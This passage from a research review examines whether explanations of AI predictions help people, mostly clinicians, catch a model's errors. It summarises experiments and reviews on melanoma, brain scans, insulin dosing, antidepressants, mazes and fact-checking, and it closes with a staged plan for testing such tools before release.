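The online retailer had only three analysts to test, but some medical experiments have recruited hundreds of clinicians. In several of these, a model's predictions made clinicians more accurate, and explanations added little. Explanations often made clinicians more confident but did not reliably help them avoid errors when the model was wrong. Reviews of the research disagree about how common exceptions are.

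### Adding help in stages

In three experiments, clinicians decided cases alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both a prediction and an explanation. The difference between the last two columns shows what the explanation added.

| Task | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling melanoma from harmless moles (balanced accuracy) | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
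| Reading brain scans (accuracy) | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Setting insulin doses (average error in units) | 8 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Results were slightly better with explanations in all three, but none of these last steps was statistically significant. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles, so the more common kind doesn't dominate.)

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed the melanoma experiment in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* to avoid a known weakness of heatmaps, which show which part of an image influenced the model but not what it detected there. A doctor who sees one corner of a mole highlighted may find a suspicious feature in that corner and assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model used it. The researchers therefore had 14 dermatologists label standard diagnostic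 features, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, in 3,611 images, and trained a model to detect them. The model diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two warning features, and its explanation named each feature and outlined it on the image.

These explanations resembled dermatologists' reasoning. The model's choice of features overlapped with a clinician's about as much as two clinicians' choices overlapped with each other (0.27 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). Unfamiliar reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain why the explanations failed to improve accuracy.

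Adding explanations to the model's predictions raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model's by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often (79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%). When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have made clinicians considerably more likely to agree with the model's mistakes.

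In the final phase, clinicians also saw which of the model's predictions were uncertain. They trusted these about as much as the confident ones, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes the brain-scan experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. The explanations were heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing a heatmap, 31% were for the worse. If all the other changes corrected a mistake, the net gain of 0.8 points means that the heatmaps changed only about 2% of the readings, apparently because most surgeons had already made up their minds.

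### Insulin doses, and explanations made to look sensible

The insulin experiment is the most encouraging of the three. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight clinicians recommended doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured how far these doses were from those recommended by a panel of three specialists. The stages were at least a week apart, and nobody told the clinicians that they were seeing the same patients again.

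The explanation reduced the average error by 0.12 units, about as much as the prediction had (0.13). Neither reduction was significant alone, but the combined reduction was (p < 0.01). The gain was significant for the four clinicians with one to three years of experience, while the performance of the four more experienced clinicians changed little.

The melanoma experiment showed a weak pattern in the other direction. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used it had the highest accuracy of any group with predictions alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Beginners may need explanations more but be less able to judge them, so it is hard to predict which group a new tool will help.

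He and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. For ten cases, they made the explanations faulty by shuffling which factors had which effects. The tool's benefit then shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians were using the explanations. However, they measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so it isn't clear how much worse the doses became.

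A different concern is how the team produced its real explanations. Doctors reviewed early versions, and engineers then added constraints that pushed the explanations towards medical knowledge. In one case, a hospital had halved a patient's lunchtime dose and the patient's blood sugar had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. After the team added a constraint, the explanation showed it as a reason for a higher dose.

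If the original explanation had misreported the model, this was an improvement. But if the model was treating the combination as a reason to lower the dose, the new explanation hid a fault a doctor would have wanted to know about. Explanations that always look sensible may help clinicians on ordinary cases, where the model is usually right, but fail to warn them when it is wrong.

### Can explanations protect clinicians from a bad model?

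Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave some clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were randomly assigned to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

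Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than with no model. With a biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not prevent the drop. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation tools.

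In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of explanation, including a placebo. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for 17 written cases. Twelve cases came with a recommendation from a simulated model, which was wrong a third of the time, and the other five had none. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice.

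The feature-based explanation listed four parts of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. Another explanation gave rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favouring sedating drugs for a patient who can't sleep. The placebo stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation shown | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
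|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.356 on average with one, so the tool did not help overall. They would have scored 0.667 by copying every recommendation.

The researchers emphasize the score of 0.262, which was significantly below the score with no recommendation (p = 0.004). But that comparison includes the harm from the wrong advice. Clinicians given wrong advice without any explanation scored 0.298, and the differences among the explanations were not significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that these explanations do not reliably prevent it, but much weaker evidence that listing the patient's features made the harm worse.

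The scores were also strangely low. Someone who always picked a fair choice would have scored 0.5, but these clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own. The specialists' standards may have differed from ordinary practice, or some participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and paid with a $20 gift card, may have taken little care. Clinicians also ignored most of the correct recommendations. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was and had some reason to ignore it.

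A smaller study found far more agreement. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, along with three kinds of explanation. Each doctor saw ten patients, and the prediction was wrong for five of them. The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

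That can't all be attributed to the explanations, because no group saw predictions without them. The correct predictions also came first, which may have built trust. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best one.

Ud Din and colleagues mention a larger experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of an automatic explanation method.

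### Cases where explanations helped

Other tests have found benefits, including the experiment described earlier in which radiologists did better with heatmaps than with scores alone. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals each. In two of them, explanations improved clinicians' decisions by leading them to accept more correct advice. In two others, explanations had the intended effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the model when its advice was incorrect. But in three studies, explanations made clinicians do worse when the model was wrong.

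A positive result can also depend on leaving out cases where the tool's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. The result may still be useful for a very accurate tool, but it can't show whether the explanations help clinicians decide when to agree with the tool's advice.

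The kind of explanation may also matter. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared explanation types for chest X-rays. In Jackson's review, explanations of the individual case raised performance in one study and agreement in another, compared with general information about the model. Comparisons between different explanations of the individual case found no difference in performance.

Similar past cases have shown some promise as explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw such cases instead of a heatmap, and specialists benefited most. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, which concerns how far a cancer has spread, radiologists could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions, but not the reasoning that led from those lesions to the cancer's stage. An explanation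 may therefore help with one kind of error but not another in the same patient.

Very few studies have been done during real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays while treating patients who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study found a significant improvement across three medical centres. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that the specialty, the setting and the design of the explanation could account for the different results. The predictions may also have contributed more to the improvement than the explanations did.

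### Why do the reviews disagree?

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging and found more favourable results. Of the 34 that measured decisions directly, 23 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

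Much of this gap probably arises because the reviews compare explanations with different things. Jackson and colleagues looked for factors that change how well clinicians perform when they already have a model. Ud Din and colleagues also included studies whose comparison group had no model. In those studies, the measured benefit of explanations includes any benefit from the prediction itself.

For example, the review counts the experiment with neurosurgeons as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction. Elsewhere, the review cites the same experiment as evidence that heatmaps added nothing significant. If the total gain counts, Chanda's experiment would also be a success, with a gain of 7 points, although 6.1 of them appeared before anyone saw an explanation.

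Study size probably matters too. The median study in the imaging review had 10 clinicians, and Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the favourable ones.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Three of these have clear results for diagnosis, and none supports adding explanations:

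- The neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from heatmaps.
- The emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses.
- A test with 28 clinicians on breast cancer found that more detailed explanations reduced accuracy, compared with the simplest version of the tool.

The largest of the eight studies had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. It compared types of explanation with one another, mainly on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The results favoured counterfactuals, which were altered images that would have changed the model's answer. Because of who took part and what was compared, the study can't show that counterfactuals would improve a doctor's diagnoses.

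The risk ratings are also limited, because the reviewers automatically gave any study with fewer than ten clinicians a high risk of bias, however well designed it was. The insulin experiment by He would fall into that group. A small group of experts can still provide useful evidence, as the fraud analysts did.

Jackson's count gives a study with 30 clinicians the same weight as one with several hundred, and some of the six studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Overall, the medical results look much like those of the general meta-analyses, with a small average benefit at best and large differences between tools.

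The two reviews agree more closely about safety. In the imaging review, 20 of 22 studies that assessed whether explanations were useful in practice had positive results. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the model was wrong, and two of those had positive results.

### What clinicians say they want

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of many interview studies, reports that clinicians often say they want an explanation mainly when they disagree with the model. Some clinicians also pointed out that they can't always explain their own diagnoses. One said, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us."

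Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. One participant said they would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk but they thought the risk was lower. They probably wouldn't look if the rating matched their own judgment.

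This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives no protection when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. It also requires the clinician to form an opinion before seeing the prediction.

Clinicians' measured behaviour doesn't fit their stated preference very well. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

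The people in the interviews may still have been right about themselves, since a physician can disagree with safe advice or fail to notice that advice is unsafe. But a designer who hides explanations behind a button can't assume that clinicians will click it when they most need to. The hospital version of He's insulin tool has such a button, while the experiment presented the explanations to everyone, so the benefit in daily use could be smaller.

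In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care about a tool that warns when a patient may be deteriorating. The staff wanted explanations to be short and optional. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. When two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, the staff generally weren't bothered. One nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was happening.

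That attitude makes sense for an alarm, since the next step is to check the patient whatever the reason, but less sense for a recommended drug or dose, which a clinician may act on without further tests. The researchers also chose only alerts that had proved correct, so the interviews don't show how staff would respond to a false alarm with a convincing explanation.

Many clinicians wanted help deciding what to do next rather than an explanation. One of Wu's participants said, "I don't need a risk assessment", because they could already judge the risk from a glance at the patient's viral load. Others hoped the explanation would help with that decision. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no way to get around, they would work on that first.

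The mock-up's explanations came from LIME, which can't show whether changing an input would improve the patient's health. A lack of transport might raise the score only because it often accompanies poverty or unstable housing, in which case arranging lifts to the clinic might not help much. A tool meant to recommend actions should be based on evidence of their effects.

Clinicians' ratings don't reliably predict how they will use a tool. The doctors in Bergomi's study preferred SHAP for its simplicity but accepted most of the wrong predictions. In Jacobs's experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but followed them less. Those who were "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Clinicians can also misjudge their own understanding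 of an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists often did when researchers tested them on six kinds of AI output and found they understood less than they thought.

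## Why do users miss a model's errors, and which designs help them?

Explanations may fail to expose a model's mistakes because users don't read them, because checking them takes too much effort, because they don't show whether the answer is right, or because any explanation reassures users. Some evidence supports each cause. Researchers have tested several remedies, and most prevent some mistakes but cause others.

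### Do users read the explanation?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) began as a comparison of ways to present explanations, but the researchers found that most participants weren't reading them closely. The 283 participants saw data on Portuguese university students, such as their grades and debts, and predicted who would drop out. They answered first on their own and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. Most of them also saw an explanation of the suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

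This was a harsh test of attention because the instruction came in the easiest case of the set. Everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so nobody had much reason to read further. In general, people took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

Skimming did not obviously make participants less accurate. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over twenty seconds, perhaps because participants spent longer on harder cases. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised overall accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what participants would have scored by always copying the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent but still rejected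 about half of the corrections they needed.

People may also put less effort into the decision itself when they see a confident prediction, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment. This saves time when the model is right, but it means that people check the model's confident mistakes least.

### Making people think first

Designers can try to slow down users who skim. Hospitals use checklists and pauses to interrupt doctors' snap judgments, and researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

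A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace in each meal, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so a user could catch the mistake by noticing that an ingredient such as rice was missing from the list.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others first had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

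| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled error recovery, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy either. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. Because most of the AI's suggestions were correct, this small loss cancelled out the large gain on the wrong ones. Forcing would therefore make most sense where missing a model's error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

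The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. No participant saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed to the low 8% figure.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though these differences were not significant. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked their display more, tended to catch fewer of the AI's errors.

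Buçinca and colleagues also compared how forcing affected people with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient about three times as often with forcing. But only people with a high need for cognition did significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing the best substitute. They got both parts right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it, compared with 3% and 6% for the others.

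Making people answer first may also lead them to reject good advice along with bad. In the student experiment, the longer people spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the AI disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Someone who sees an explanation can check it, do the task without it, or accept the model's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they could gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. For example, when the task is to guess the fat in a meal from a photograph, guessing it from an explanation that lists the ingredients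 is about as hard.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The basic explanation highlighted a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

| Change to the task or explanation | Effect on over-reliance |
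|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path in small and medium mazes | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path in large mazes | Fell |
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") instead of a highlighted path | Rose, to about the level with no explanation |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero among 15 people |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Fell |

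In the large mazes, highlighted paths also improved accuracy. The written directions described the same kind of path, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step, and apparently many didn't. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. It may also explain some of the failures in other experiments, because a fraud analyst who compares six highlighted inputs with the rest of an order has already done much of the work of reviewing it. By contrast, the warning message in the apartment experiments helped by sparing people the effort of spotting an odd detail among the other numbers.

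The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, though. Anyone who followed the highlighted path to the end was certain to find the AI's mistake, whereas an explanation of a wrong medical prediction may look sensible. The blue path is even less realistic, because software that can detect where the path crosses a wall could reject that exit and try another. The result shows that people abandon answers they know are wrong, but designers can rarely show them which answers are wrong.

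### Can the user verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Suppose a tool says that 8,633 is not a prime number. If it explains that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the user can confirm this by multiplying, which is much faster than finding the factors. If it instead reports that the last digit contributed most to its prediction, the user learns something about the model but still doesn't know whether the number is prime.

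On this view, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to the model. The multiplication shows that the number isn't prime, however the model reached its answer. A list of four hundred weights wouldn't let the user check that answer, even if the list were accurate. Some explanations can verify only one kind of answer. For example, no single multiplication can confirm that a number *is* prime.

Feature attributions sometimes expose an error, as when a model predicts lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why attributions seldom help. The model's reason for a wrong prediction can sound plausible, and a user may reject a correct prediction because the model made it for a bad reason. A user who rightly rejects a prediction still has to solve the problem from scratch.

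To support their argument, they compiled 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in only five, including one of the maze experiments. In all five, the person and model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it wasn't clear that the explanations had contributed, since people did as well with only predictions and confidence scores.

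The pattern is striking, but it's a weak test of the theory because the researchers classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they decided that the written arguments about law school questions in Bansal's experiment didn't allow verification, although a reader could compare each argument with the question. People can also miss errors when they're able to verify the answers, as they did with most of a language model's errors on visual puzzles.

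A more serious objection is that people often can't check the right answer when they make a real decision. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years, and people may discover that an order was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains. Fok and Weld accept this and conclude that no explanation method will help much with such decisions. That may be too pessimistic, because users can often check part of an answer. Fok and Weld themselves expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help.

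When users can't verify a model's answer, it is also less clear what counts as relying on the model correctly. A bank might receive two identical loan applications, and a model might predict that both borrowers will repay when only one does. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it correctly once and over-relied on it once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld instead define reliance as appropriate if people follow the model whenever it is *more likely* than they are to be right. To do that, users need to know when the model is reliable, which an explanation of its reasons may not show.

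### Does an explanation reassure people?

An explanation might also make people more confident simply by being there. Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied this possibility using placebo explanations. People may also overestimate how well they understand a system. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Chromik and colleagues (2021) examined it in explainable AI.

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) looked for both kinds of effect. They asked 30 people, most of them graduate students, to judge whether medical articles belonged to the topics a model had assigned. Each person judged 12 articles with only the model's predicted topic and 12 that also had a confidence score and highlighted sentences.

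| | Prediction only | With confidence score and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Confidence in their judgments (1–7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Self-rated understanding of the predictions (1–7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |
| Seconds per article | 105 | 120 |

Confidence and self-rated understanding rose sharply with the features, but accuracy did not change significantly. People agreed with the model about equally often with and without the features. The features seem to have made people surer of their own judgments without making them more willing to accept the model's.

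Interviews suggested how this happened. Most participants used the features to double-check a decision they had already made, which could easily make them feel more certain without changing the answer. Many looked at the confidence score before reading, and a high score led them to expect an easy case. Some then read only the highlighted sentences. A few thought a score near 50% meant the model was fairly confident, when it meant the model was almost completely unsure. The highlights were also useful. One participant learned from them that "plasma" was a good sign of an article on hematology, the study of blood.

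In the student experiment, written explanations more clearly persuaded people to follow the AI. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read explanations in sentences adopted the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them decide when to follow it. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample and may not replicate.

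Users can become falsely confident even without explanations. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people talked with a language model, and some saw a display of its internal activity. Those who saw the display became better at anticipating and judging the model's behaviour, without spending more time on the task. The others became more confident but no more accurate. The experiment did not test whether the display helped people make better decisions with the model's advice.

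### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

A tool could stop making recommendations if people accept them too easily. Tim Miller, who co-wrote the "inmates" paper, has proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the user to weigh it. Such a tool might show a fraud analyst that the addresses on an order don't match, but that the customer has bought from the store for six years. It would not give a risk score for the analyst to accept or reject.

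Evaluative AI should keep users involved in the decision and make them less likely to settle on one answer too early. It also addresses the problem that users who reject a wrong recommendation get no help finding the right answer. Fok and Weld classify evaluative AI as a kind of cognitive forcing, and warn that forcing people to think harder tends to make decisions slower and more tiring.

The closest evidence for evaluative AI, which withholds recommendations, is mixed. Language-model comments on every option helped people answer logic questions, but in Bansal's experiments, arguments for the two most likely answers helped no more than a confidence score. Both tests also gave people a recommendation, so neither truly tested the idea. Shu's experiment gave people hints about social media posts without a verdict, but even the best hints left them far less accurate than a model that gave verdicts.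 When a model is that much better than its users, hiding its answer could cause more errors than it prevents.

### Showing where the model tends to fail

A tool can keep its recommendation and add information about when to doubt it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people who predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The model was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers trained a decision tree on the model's past mistakes to sort Californians into groups for which the model did well or badly. One display showed the model's accuracy for similar people, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". Another showed the model's confidence in each prediction, and a third showed only its overall accuracy of 80%.

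The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that in four, the track record and the confidence score were both below 80%, which correctly suggested doubt, and in the other four, both were misleadingly high. The last two columns below compare the odds that people followed a wrong prediction with the odds in the prediction-only group.

| Display | Accuracy | Odds of following, low score shown | Odds of following, high score shown |
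|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | – | – |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Record on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

Both the confidence score and the track record helped people reject wrong predictions that looked doubtful, but made them more likely to accept wrong predictions that looked reliable. Across the model's eight mistakes, neither display significantly changed how often people followed it. But people followed more of its correct predictions, which probably explains most of the gain in accuracy.

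In the experiment's original results, when the model was wrong but confident, people with track records followed it *more* than people who saw only predictions. They followed it somewhat less than people with confidence scores did, but that difference was not significant. But *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article about the same experiment, recommends track records for doctors and describes them as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

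The benefit to accuracy is also uncertain. The published tests compare each display with a no-model group, which the researchers recruited separately. A rough calculation suggests that the track record's 2.5-point advantage over the prediction alone could easily be chance. The experiment also couldn't show whether a track record helps users catch mistakes they would miss with a confidence score, because the researchers chose cases where the two displays agreed.

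Telling users about specific weaknesses can work better. In a bird identification task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the AI confused two types of woodpecker. On those birds, people who saw only its predictions did worse than people working alone, but describing the problem to users removed this harm. In another task, descriptions did not improve accuracy on the cases they described. People became more accurate mainly because they relied on the AI more for the other cases. That is still a benefit, but it depends on developers having found the model's important weaknesses. A warning about one weakness might make users less alert to an unknown one.

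### Learning from the outcomes

People might learn when to doubt a model by seeing how its predictions turn out. The most hopeful pattern in the re-examined meta-analysis was that explanations were associated with better results when people also learned the correct answers. Berger and colleagues point out that most experiments give people little chance to learn. The typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. In three studies with enough detail to follow people over time, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the task gave them useful clues.

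Feedback was not enough to make explanations useful in Bansal's experiments or in the one by Marusich and colleagues. In the speed-dating experiments, feedback led some people to move away from the model's next prediction after one bad prediction. When outcomes depend partly on luck, one mistake is weak evidence about whether the next prediction will be right.

Real jobs often provide worse feedback than experiments do. A fraud analyst may wait weeks to learn that an approved order was fraudulent, and may never learn whether a blocked one was genuine. Practice on past cases with known outcomes would give faster and fuller feedback, although the lessons could go out of date as fraudsters change their methods.

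### Keeping the two judgments separate

The methods so far try to make people better at judging advice. The tie-breaking procedure in *Beyond AI advice* does not require people to judge advice. Each person decides without seeing the model's answer, and a second person is consulted only when the first disagrees with the model. The procedure was more accurate than explained advice in most comparisons, and more accurate than advice without explanations in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For the dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, adding explanations to the model's predictions helped little, but the procedure raised accuracy by about three points.

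Berger and colleagues compared what happened when the first person and the model disagreed:

| | Person sees the model's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: final answer is correct | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong: final answer is correct | 80% | 47% |

The procedure therefore catches fewer of the model's errors than giving people the advice does. It is more accurate overall because the models in these datasets were right 77% of the time, and people who saw advice often refused to change a wrong answer. On average, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, it prevents about three mistakes for each extra model error it misses. If an uncaught model error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, giving people the advice would be better.

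Results depended heavily on the second person's skill, which is why the procedure did badly on Lai and Tan's fake reviews. Because only disagreements need a second opinion, an organization could have junior staff judge first and a senior colleague break the ties.

The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing answers that people had given on their own. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed, and might approach the case differently. The procedure also automatically accepts any mistake that the first person and the model share.

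The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment divides the work differently. The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people get the uncertain ones along with its prediction. The online retailer already does something similar, since its analysts see only orders with middling scores. This saves their attention for the cases where they are most likely to help, but no analyst will see an order placed with a stolen card if it scores under 500.

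## What guidance follows for designing and testing a tool before release?

No design described so far works in every setting, so a team has to test its own tool with its own users. Cheap tests can rule out bad ideas before an experiment, and tests during live work can reveal problems that an experiment misses. The table gives one workable order for these tests. Its last column reflects judgment informed by the experiments described earlier.

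| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Change or remove a feature if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and observation | How people decide now, and what they want to know | Whether knowing it would improve their decisions | It answers no question that comes up in the work |
| Prototype sessions, with users thinking aloud | Which parts people misread | How people behave when nobody asks them to talk | People still misread it after a redesign |
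| Simulated users | Whether a display contains the information needed to answer a question | Whether people will notice and use that information | Software trained on the display answers no better with the feature than without it |
| Controlled experiment on past cases | Effects on agreement with correct predictions, error recovery, time and cost | Effects of workload, habit and real consequences | Costly errors increase, or people slow down and decide no better |
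| Silent running beside live work | How the model and its explanations behave on current cases | How people react to them | Explanations are often late, missing or nonsensical |
| Limited live pilot | Whether people use the feature at work, and whether it does great harm | Small effects on rare errors | People ignore it, or errors pass a limit set in advance |

A team with time for only two stages should probably choose observation and the controlled experiment. Observation shows what the tool needs to do, and the experiment shows whether a feature helps it do that.

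### Watching and asking: the case of Sibyl

Sibyl, a tool for child welfare screening, is a good example of the early stages. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (*Sibyl*, 2021) designed it with a county in Colorado, where teams of social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Dismissing a real case may leave a child in danger, and investigating without cause can do a family lasting harm. A linear model with 461 inputs gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and Sibyl was meant to explain that score.

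The researchers first spent two days watching screeners work without the score. Teams took five to ten minutes per case, and spent much of that time weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". The researchers then asked 19 screeners, in three teams, to review old cases with the score. The screeners tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their own judgment, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

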